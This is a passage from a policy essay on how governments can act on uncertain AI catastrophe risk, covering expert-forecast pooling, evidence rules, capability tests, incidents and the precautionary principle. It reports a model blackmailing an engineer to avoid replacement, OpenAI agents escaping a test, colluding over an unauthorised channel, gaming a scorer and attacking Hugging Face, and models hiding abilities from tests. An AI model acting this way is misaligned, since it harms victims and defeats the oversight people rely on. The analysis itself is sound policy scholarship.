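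Governments use expert judgment when data are scarce. *We're only in it for the knowledge?*, a paper on environmental health, cites examples from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US Environmental Protection Agency. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* calls formal elicitation one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. These are precedents for consulting experts about AI, but the best examples check expert judgments against real data, which nobody can do for forecasts of extinction. According to Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, the World Health Organization did this in a study completed in 2016, in which 74 experts estimated how diseases spread through food. Organisers could do something similar for forecasts of AI-assisted fraud or hacking, which happen often enough to be counted.

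The sixth premise is the weaker of the two about legitimacy. A citizen may reasonably reject the claim that extinction has a 10 percent chance, but would find it much harder to reject the claim that many people who build AI consider extinction a serious possibility, since anyone can look at the survey data. A government that gives the second claim as its reason does not ask anyone to accept a contested number. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on the policy the government wants to justify.

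Narayanan and Kapoor think mainly about justifying a rule to the people it would restrict. But the people whom an unregulated technology might kill have not agreed to that risk, and they could ask the government to justify leaving them exposed.

### Whether inaction also needs a probability

As AI Impacts points out, a decision to leave a technology alone also rests on a guess. Suppose a government rejects a rule that would cost $100 million and might prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. If it decided by comparing costs and benefits, it must think the rule would lower the probability of disaster by less than 1 in 10,000. Someone who says nobody can estimate such probabilities has no better grounds for believing the reduction is below that figure than for believing it is above it.

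Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a state does not need a probability to leave people alone, because freedom is the default and only restrictions need justifying. That answer is consistent, but it rests on a political principle rather than on the unreliability of forecasts. It is also more persuasive against a ban on open models than against requiring a billion-dollar company to publish its safety tests.

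They have more trouble defending their own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know this if estimates of the risk are worthless, and Hickman asks how much the risk would increase. The claim doesn't strictly contradict their position, because one can think a policy will backfire without being able to say how large the original danger was. But a forecast about the effects of regulation has no better reference class than a forecast about AI.

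Another reader argued, against both sides, that a government choosing a policy needs to know how much it would change the risk, which a single probability of doom does not show. With asteroids, one can estimate the danger without intervention and then how much a deflection programme would help. With AI there is no clear baseline without intervention, because companies already try to make their products do what users want. The tournament's low estimates also lack a clear baseline, since some forecasters expected good regulation.

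### Policies that do not depend on the number

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and they see a use for forecasts of nearer, more measurable outcomes, such as AI's effect on jobs.

This is sensible advice, and many supporters of regulation could accept it. But it still requires some estimation because, as Hickman points out, somebody has to say what the range is. And a policy chosen because it helps if the risk is negligible may be far too weak if the risk is 30 percent. The reader who asked about backfiring policies wanted the test to apply at both ends, so that a policy also has to be adequate if the danger is great. Few policies could pass at both ends of a range that wide, so it is tempting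 to reduce the estimates to one figure.

### How to combine five estimates

If five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 30 percent, the mean is 7.2 percent and the median is 1 percent.

A third method, popular among forecasters, is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 30 percent becomes odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying the five experts' odds gives about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹. The fifth root of that is 0.0074, which converts back to a probability of 0.74 percent.

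The mean is therefore nearly ten times the geometric result, though the opinions are the same. The methods also respond to different experts:

| Method | Original estimates | Highest rises from 30% to 60% | Lowest falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.2% | 13.2% | 7.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.74% | 0.95% | 0.30% |

As in the surveys, the highest answers dominate the mean. That is easy to defend if one of the five experts is right and nobody knows which, a case that *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021) describes. Each expert then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the probability of catastrophe is the mean of their answers. Under this assumption, a regulator who wants to calculate expected loss by multiplying the probability by the damage should prefer the mean.

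But a single badly wrong estimate can greatly distort the mean. In a counterexample from the comments on that post, nine people correctly say that a lottery ticket has a 1-in-100-million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would wrongly suggest that the ticket is a very good investment. Other commenters noted that on Metaculus questions with known answers, the median and the average of log odds (equivalent to the geometric method) have consistently been more accurate than the mean. Those are ordinary forecasting questions, and it is unknown whether the result also holds for extinction.

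The geometric method has its own oddities. A single answer of 0 percent makes the pooled result zero whatever the other experts think, and a single answer of 100 percent makes it 100. Both answers occur in the 2023 AI Impacts data, so the method does not work there until someone alters them. The result can also depend on how the organiser divides up the possibilities. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* describes two forecasters who agree that there is a 50 percent chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be light or heavy. Pooling their views on all three outcomes geometrically raises the chance of no rain above 51 percent. A survey that separated extinction from permanent disempowerment could have the same problem.

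All three methods assume that the right probability lies within the range of the experts' estimates. This assumption fails when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. If two people start at 50 percent and each independently finds evidence that moves them to 25 percent, someone who has both pieces should estimate 10 percent. AI researchers mostly know the same arguments, so their estimates should not be combined this way, and agreement among many of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

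Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the general AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for human researchers. Kauk warns that the models probably reflect their training data, which includes published expert polls. Adding their answers to an expert survey would make the field look more united without adding much evidence.

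The forecasting-contest essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* shows how much the method of combining real survey answers can change the result. It surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps leading from the invention of human-level AI to catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7 percent. The essay then built 5,000 simulated forecasts, picking one respondent's answer at random for each step, and took their geometric mean, which was 1.6 percent. About half the simulated forecasts were below 3 percent, because one low answer at any step makes the product small, while about one in 20 were 50 percent or higher.

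The essay's exercise does not support its conclusion that people who worry about AI overestimate the risk. The ordinary mean of the imaginary forecasts stays close to 18.7 percent, as it must when the answers are picked independently. The essay gets a lower figure because it uses a different kind of average, not because the respondents were uncertain. The exercise does show that someone could hold these views and think the danger is probably small, with some chance that it is enormous.

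Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no way of pooling opinions suits every occasion. One option they discuss is to represent the group's opinion as an interval instead of a single number. If one person says 20 percent and another says 40, the group's opinion is the whole interval from 20 to 40 percent. For the five experts it would run from 0.01 to 30 percent. Even an interval that wide can be used to separate the decisions that depend on the disagreement from those that don't. Suppose a reporting rule is justified if the risk is above 0.005 percent, and a halt to training only if it is above 5 percent. All five estimates are high enough to justify the reporting rule. The mean is high enough to justify the halt, but the median and the geometric mean are not, so a government that ordered a halt on the basis of these opinions would be relying on its choice of formula.

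### What the disagreement can show

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that nobody knows the objective probability of AI doom, but argues that experts' estimates are high enough for the danger to deserve serious attention. It lists eight prominent people whose estimates range from 10 to 99.9 percent. The list includes no sceptics, so it is weak evidence of the size of the risk, but the conclusion does not depend on it. After months of debate, the tournament superforecasters, among the least worried people surveyed, still put the chance of extinction through AI this century at 0.38 percent.

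Disagreement among experts makes the risk credible, in the sense that a government would be unreasonable to dismiss it, but doesn't establish how large the risk is. It wouldn't even make the risk credible if one side had no reasons for its view. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they predicted an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would rightly ask for their evidence before paying attention. It is fair to ask for evidence about AI risk too, and those who worry about it can at least point to systems that have already pursued goals their makers did not intend.

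If the estimates are only a way of signalling that some experts think the risk is significant, Narayanan and Kapoor write, "so be it", though they would rather the experts said so in plain words. A credible risk of unknown size is enough to justify finding out more, and it can support rules that would be worth having whichever estimate in the range is correct. To justify halting AI training, a government would need evidence that rules out the lower estimates, and asking more experts for their probabilities is unlikely to produce it.

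## Which evidence counts before a catastrophe has happened

A government can learn things from tests, experiments and accidents involving real AI systems that it can't learn from any survey of experts. But this evidence takes time to study, and developers may release several new models before anyone has finished studying an old one. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the resulting choice the evidence dilemma. If a government acts too early, it may adopt rules that achieve nothing or do harm, and bad rules can be hard to remove. But if it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed to serious harm.

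Bengio and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 experts, including Narayanan and Kapoor, recommend no policies. They find far better evidence for some dangers than for others. Researchers have studied AI-generated media and cybersecurity in the real world, but for dangers that depend on future abilities, the evidence is mostly laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theory. The dilemma is worst for those dangers, which include the ones that might be irreversible.

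Evidence of a predicted harm sometimes appears quickly. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 edition of the safety report discussed AI-assisted cyberattacks in largely hypothetical terms, while the 2026 edition describes real ones. A yearly review can also go out of date within months. The 2026 edition, which covers work published before December 2025, concluded that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked other companies. People did regain control, so the conclusion may still hold.

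### The demand for evidence first

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several demands of this kind. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, including Narayanan, made the most careful one in 2024, arguing that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of the risk.

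1. A highly committal rule, such as a ban, is expensive and hard to reverse.
2. Officials who do not understand how a harm would come about cannot tell which rule would prevent it.
3. A badly chosen rule may cause harm itself, or convince people that somebody has dealt with the problem.
4. Officials should therefore have good evidence of a risk before they adopt a highly committal rule against it.

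The second premise is the most important because it applies even to people who are sure the danger is real. For instance, a limit on the largest models would do little good if the danger came from small ones that anyone can copy.

Bommasani and the others also wanted research on marginal risk, meaning how much AI adds to what people could already do without it. A chatbot that repeats a hacking lesson from a textbook adds very little. California's legislators accepted a version of this idea when they excluded harm caused by information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere.

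A later article in *Science* makes the position harder to dismiss as an excuse for delay. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. They want policymakers to look for ways to produce evidence faster where experts disagree about a risk. A summary from the research institute Stanford HAI, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, adds that governments should help scientists reach a consensus, including on what they don't yet know.

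Stanford HAI admits that scientific agreement will be difficult to reach. It could also take a very long time, judging by the forecasting tournaments, in which months of structured debate changed few minds. A government that accepts the whole programme still has to decide what to do in the meantime.

### Why the evidence may never arrive

Casper and colleagues argue that a government can set a standard so high that nobody can gather the evidence needed to meet it, though they do not reject evidence itself.

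Much of that evidence belongs to the companies that a law would restrict. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers could not learn from the mistake. Companies also have a legal reason not to put problems in writing. Casper and colleagues quote advice to businesses warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help somebody sue.

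Outside investigators need the company's permission, and the company can attach terms to it. After the July attack, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that three people worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. This access was unusually generous, but it did not cover two of the questions a regulator would most want answered. According to the report, the agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective and how far the agents had penetrated.

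Some harms are much easier to measure than others. Developers can test whether a model will insult an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice often remains after training has removed the insults. Nobody can safely run a full-scale test of a catastrophe, and a clean record is weak evidence that one will not happen. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would have had a 39 percent chance of surviving the first nine.

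As a historical warning, Casper and colleagues note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades saying the science was too uncertain to justify action, and that a cancer doctor told the US Congress much the same about smoking in 1965. They also point out that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its seventeen signatories had ties to AI or technology companies.

Undisclosed interests are a good reason to read an argument more carefully, but they do not refute it. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect. By 1965 doctors had many studies linking smoking to deaths, and the industry was trying to obscure the findings. No comparable body of research on AI catastrophe exists. Companies can also have reasons to exaggerate danger as well as to hide it. The bias that Casper and colleagues describe means that a lack of public evidence should reassure a government much less than it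 would if outsiders could investigate freely, but it doesn't show that AI is more dangerous than it looks.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it counts in favour of a process rule, because such a rule can improve understanding.

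They list 15 goals for rules of this kind. Governments could, for example, require developers to do the following:

- register their frontier models
- assess the risks of each model, and have an independent party assess them too
- report serious incidents promptly
- document how they would shut a model down
- refrain from punishing employees who report violations

Written records are central to the plan. If the law required developers to document risks, they could not keep quiet about them, and courts could compare one developer's records with its competitors'. A company whose precautions looked poor by comparison would be in a weak position if sued. Casper and colleagues hope this would push companies to improve on one another's safety work.

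By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals and partly adopted five. The United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. No jurisdiction they examined had given courts the power to compare records. California has since made some progress through the publication duties in SB 53.

Some object that process rules would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. Others fear that process rules would lead to harsher ones. Casper and colleagues answer that if the records persuade legislators to go further, evidence will have changed policy, which is what advocates of evidence-based policy say they want. This is a good answer as long as legislators read the records fairly.

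Casper and colleagues also write that process rules often have no substantial downside. That is probably true of registration, which mostly means extra paperwork. But the July attack began in an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, so collecting evidence can itself be dangerous. A law that required such tests would also need to require secure places to run them.

The remaining disagreement with Bommasani and colleagues is fairly narrow. Both groups want governments to help produce evidence, and both accept that ignorance can count against the most restrictive rules. They differ mainly over how much evidence the law should make companies hand over, and how suspicious to be of people who ask for more evidence.

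### Capability tests

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tells it to try. The most prominent recent example involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to find weaknesses in their own software.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next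 best model.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got similar scores on several tests and its release led to no disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review, combined about fifteen sets of test results and distinguished between finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 in exploiting flaws, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. Some of the comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used a weaker early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

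Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. In May, 21 organisations recorded more than three and a half times as many serious flaws as in an equivalent period of 2025. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have found more because they searched harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, confirmed only one minor flaw from the model's findings, which included several false alarms.

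These results show that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once somebody has given it a way in. AISI cautions that its simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it cannot say whether the model would beat a well-defended system. A catastrophe would also require somebody hostile to get such a model and use it against something that many lives depend on. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an earlier OpenAI model, they made the general point that the size and probability of a risk depend on many things besides what a model can do.

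### Controlled experiments

A capability test cannot show what a model will do when no one has told it to cause harm. Researchers study that by putting a model in an artificial situation, watching how it behaves, and then changing one detail at a time.

In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails revealing that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of runs, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing*. The rate was the same even when the researchers described the replacement as more capable and as sharing Claude's values, which makes it less likely that the model was trying to stop a worse one from taking over.

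The experiment shows that a model can use harmful means to avoid replacement without being told to. The 84 percent figure does not measure how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers supplied both the threat and the material for blackmail. The model may also have detected that the situation was artificial. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes results hard to interpret. A model might behave better when it detects that it is being observed, or it might play along with a scenario that looks like fiction.

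Blackmailing one engineer is also far from disempowering humanity. The model would have to act this way outside the laboratory, and its threats would have to work on people who could still switch it off.

### Incidents and near misses

Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because near misses are far more common than crashes and often have similar causes. AI incidents can be useful in the same way, and they have an advantage over experiments because nobody designed them to produce an alarming result.

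Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing AI models and data, published *Security incident disclosure* on July 16, 2026. The disclosure reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of the company's systems and reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. It did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

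OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them shared messages through an unauthorised channel and helped one another cheat. Greenblatt reports that around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. One agent wrote in its private reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. The agents had misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their results.

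OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". Large numbers of AI agents attacked a real company over several days without any human directing them to. Before July, a sceptic could reasonably say that AI systems attacked people only in scenarios written by researchers. The incident is close to the kind of demonstration that sceptics in the 2023 forecasting debate said would change their minds.

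The incident was still far from a catastrophe. The agents were trying to get a better test score, and METR and Redwood found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Staff at both companies detected them and shut them out. None of the companies' accounts mentions deaths or damage near the $1 billion in California's definition. A permanent loss of control would require agents that could keep operating despite determined efforts to stop them, and the incident provides little evidence about whether agents can do that.

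Misuse by people leaves different evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In five of them, scientists used Claude for biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Some of the work had links to state or military institutions, and several users disguised their location or what they were doing. One project involved changes that might make a virus more dangerous, and Anthropic's automatic filter blocked the requests for help with it. Anthropic banned the operator of the service behind that project, but the operator returned within days.

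Anthropic does not describe these cases as attempts to build biological weapons. It says it is not asserting that the scientists intended harm, and that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. In a project on bird flu, the researcher used older, weaker models, which provided mostly clerical help. The cases do show that people doing risky research want the best American models enough to evade restrictions on them, but not that anyone intended to make a weapon, that anyone succeeded, or that AI would have made the difference. Anthropic also withheld the names of the institutions, partly to protect the scientists, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation.

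The same document's evidence on cybercrime is much firmer, because the victims suffered losses. Criminals using Claude stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, and a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations. These attackers used Anthropic's ordinary models, not the Mythos class. Their success shows that AI already helps people cause serious harm. But data theft is far less severe than mass deaths, and no number of thefts would establish that a much larger attack is likely.

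### If-then commitments

One response to the evidence dilemma is an if-then commitment, which states in advance what someone must do if a particular finding is made. For instance, a developer might promise that if a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, it will not release the model without stronger safeguards. People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment, because those who think the finding will never come expect the promise to require little beyond the tests.

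In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most such plans remain voluntary, though a few governments have begun to write parts of them into law.

The wording of the company's trigger determines what happens when test results are ambiguous. Stronger safeguards could apply only if tests show that a model is dangerous, or they could apply unless tests show that it is not, in which case ambiguous results also require action. Anthropic took the more cautious course with Claude Opus 4, switching on stricter protections against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a precaution because the model's test results had improved. Several other developers also added safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out that their models would help novices. This approach produces more false positives,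 meaning precautions against dangers that turn out not to exist.

Either kind of trigger can fail if the test misses an ability. Suppose that 20 percent of new models have a dangerous ability, and that a test detects it 70 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes still has a 7 percent chance of being dangerous. If models learn to recognise the test and hide what they can do, so that the test detects only 30 percent of dangerous models, that chance rises to 15 percent. A regulator would then learn very little from a pass, because the chance was only 20 percent before the test.

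Testers can also miss an ability because they stop too soon. Mythos Preview kept improving on AISI's simulated attacks up to the limit of the computing budget, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger one. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. A rule based on that result would have treated the ability as absent, but according to Epoch AI, AISI later reported that the version Anthropic had released to its partners succeeded in three of ten attempts.

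A commitment that applies only when a company releases a model takes effect too late to cover what the model does inside the company beforehand. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Even a perfectly worded trigger does not help unless the finding reaches someone with the authority to act on it. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the unauthorised channel or understand how significant it was.

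A company may also move a threshold once a model reaches it, because a commitment that was hypothetical when written may then mean delaying a product while competitors go ahead. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to say so publicly.

Companies sometimes have good reason to revise a threshold, because tests become too easy. AISI expects that as models improve, tests on simulated networks without defences will no longer distinguish the best models from one another. A threshold tied to such a test would eventually become useless. But outsiders can struggle to tell whether a company has revised a threshold honestly or for its own convenience, especially when the company writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. A government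 could make this easier to tell by requiring companies to publish their reasons, applying any looser threshold only to later models, and letting an independent body reject the change.

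## The precautionary principle

Under an if-then commitment, nobody has to act until a test finds something. Supporters of the precautionary principle want governments to act earlier when the possible harm is grave enough. The name covers a family of principles that permit or require action against a serious threat before scientists have established it. Much of their appeal comes from cases such as asbestos, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

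The idea behind the precautionary principle is hard to reject. Discussing AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Turning this idea into a rule for governments is difficult, and some well-known attempts have absurd results.

### Harm, evidence and response

The philosopher Neil Manson found that every version of the principle specifies how grave the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what response follows if both conditions hold. Well-known versions differ widely on these points.

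| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Short of full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions; whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |
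| Strong version, as in the UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) | Any potential adverse effect | Effects not fully understood | Do not proceed |

If Principle 15 applied to AI, a legislature could not reject a rule on incident reporting merely because nobody had proved that AI would cause a catastrophe. It could still reject the rule for costing too much or achieving too little.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), called weak versions like this one unobjectionable, and later dismissed them as trivial because he thought everyone already followed them. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in many past cases, opponents of regulation used the lack of proof as an argument against acting even when there was some evidence of harm. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that even a weak version rules out some ways of making decisions. For example,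 a government that refused to consider any AI rule until it had a reliable probability of extinction would be treating uncertainty as a reason for inaction.

Principle 15 is less useful against people who deny that a threat exists, because they can accept the principle and say that it does not apply. When California considered its 2024 safety bill, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress objected that the bill's nightmare scenarios had "no basis in reality", as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) report in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*.

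The Wingspread statement goes further by shifting the burden of proof. It came out of a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. Under this standard, a developer would have to show its model was safe, so an ambiguous test result would delay the release. American drug regulation already works this way. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) describes how companies must test a new drug extensively, in the laboratory and on people, before the government lets them sell it.

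But a drug trial tests a particular treatment for a particular disease, while a general-purpose model can do thousands of things. Nobody has designed a trial that would show a model will never help build a weapon or evade control. The Wingspread statement does not specify how convincing the proof must be. If regulators demanded near-certainty, no frontier model could pass, and the requirement would amount to the strong version of the principle.

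### Why the strong version forbids every option

Sunstein's main objection to the strong version is that nobody can follow it. His argument has three premises:

1. The strong version forbids any course of action that might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative.
2. Leaving an activity unregulated might cause serious harm.
3. Regulating it might also cause serious harm.

If all three are true, the strong version forbids both regulating and not regulating, and so gives a government no guidance.

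Most of Sunstein's examples support the third premise. Long drug trials protect patients from bad medicines but also keep good ones from people who need them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Regulation also costs money, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Some researchers have estimated that every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one extra death, while others put the figure at $15 million or $50 million. By the $7 million estimate, a stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water, at a cost of about $200 million a year, might have led to nearly 30 deaths annually. The limit might also have saved more than 100 lives a year, or as few as six. Sunstein does not endorse any of these estimates, and his argument does not depend on them, because the strong version of the principle requires only a possible harm.

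A pause in training frontier models raises the same problem. Continuing might produce a model that escapes human control, while pausing may delay treatments for sick people and might leave the lead to a less careful developer. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, points out that AI has already sped up vaccine development and made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins. The strong version of the principle therefore forbids both pausing and continuing. Baum (2014) uses the term "great downside dilemma" for a choice between risking catastrophe by using a technology and living without its benefits.

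Defenders of precaution reply that few people hold the version Sunstein attacks. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Steel also examined cases that critics had called excessive precaution. In many of them, governments had not regulated at all. Where they had, the rules were mostly limited and fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin.

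This reply succeeds for modest AI rules. A duty to publish risk assessments might waste money, but it is hard to see how it could cause mass deaths. A pause is harder to defend this way, because a less careful developer could take the lead and then lose control of its model. The pause would then have contributed to the disaster its supporters feared. Restricting the principle to catastrophic harm does not solve this problem, because both pausing and not pausing could lead to catastrophe.

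### The rule against ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, restrict the principle to dangers that could spread through a whole system and cause ruin, meaning a total loss from which nobody can recover. For humanity, ruin would be extinction or something similarly final. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is good enough for small-scale nuclear power, because an accident would do mainly local damage.

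Part of the case for the precautionary principle is that small risks of ruin add up. If an activity has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing ruin each time, the chance of surviving *n* repetitions is 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 37 percent for 10,000 repetitions and less than 1 percent for 50,000. Each repetition looks reasonable by itself, but a society that keeps accepting such risks will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

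This calculation is a good warning against judging each new AI model separately, but its conclusion depends on the risk per model staying roughly constant. If the first model carried a 1 percent chance of ruin and better safety methods halved the risk with each later model, the total risk would stay below 2 percent however many models companies built. If more capable models are more dangerous, the total could grow much faster than in the original example. The calculation does not establish whether the risk per model is falling or rising.

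Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But continuing AI development has some chance of ending in extinction, and so does halting it, since AI might have helped to stop a pandemic or some other disaster. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, so a government cannot use this argument to choose between them. Sunstein's objection to the strong version of the principle applies here as well.

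They avoid this partly by limiting the rule to "genuine" risks of ruin and treating some natural risks as practically zero. That is sensible, but somebody then has to decide which risks are genuine, which is what people dispute about AI. Their own use of the rule, to call for severe limits on genetically modified crops, is not encouraging, and Sunstein now considers the example badly out of date. They could answer that years without a disaster prove little about ruin, since a ruinous event needs to happen only once.

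AI does fit their description in one respect, because developers run copies of the same model all over the world and a fault could appear everywhere at once. But the rule would cover only the most extreme harms that AI laws address. An accident that killed 51 people, for example, would meet California's threshold for catastrophe but fall far short of ruin.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

A different approach is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this maximin, because it maximises the minimum. It requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody has reliable ones.

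Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields either 7 or 6 units of value and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 units to avoid a possible loss of 1.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he takes from John Rawls:

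- **No reliable odds:** nobody can say with any confidence how likely the outcomes are.
- **Little interest in the gains:** the people choosing care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- **Unacceptable outcomes:** the options that maximin rejects could turn out in ways that people could hardly accept.
- **Realistic outcomes:** the threat is credible.

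Gardiner imagines a choice between two options. With the first, you either get $100 or get shot. With the second, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second, because an extra $50 is worth so little compared with your life.

Existential risk from AI probably meets Gardiner's condition that reliable odds be unavailable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restrictions on the ground that the published estimates are too unreliable for policy, but their argument also supports the view that this condition is met. Sunstein points out that complete uncertainty is rare in regulation and that officials can often give a range. But in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years. The condition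 is harder to meet for frequent harms such as AI-assisted fraud.

There is more dispute over whether the threat is realistic. Hopster notes that scholars of the principle seem to agree that it requires a realistic possibility of harm, not a far-fetched fantasy. Ethics Unwrapped says AI clearly threatens serious enough harm but questions whether the scientific evidence is strong enough to trigger the principle. The answer depends on the danger. A hostile person with enough help could cause a pandemic with an engineered pathogen using existing kinds of technology. Loss of control is more speculative, but it is hard to call it a fantasy after OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026. No one has comparable evidence for the further step from loss of control to extinction.

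Extinction is plainly an unacceptable outcome. But for maximin to help, the cautious option must have a better worst case than the alternative, and a halt to AI training might not. Suppose that advanced AI would be worth 100 units to the world if it proved safe and would cost 1,000 if it proved dangerous. The figures are invented, but they show the problem:

| Choice | If AI proves safe | If AI proves dangerous |
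|---|---|---|
| Continue | +100 | −1,000 |
| Halt, and everyone else halts | 0 | 0 |
| Halt, while a rival continues | +50 | −1,000 |

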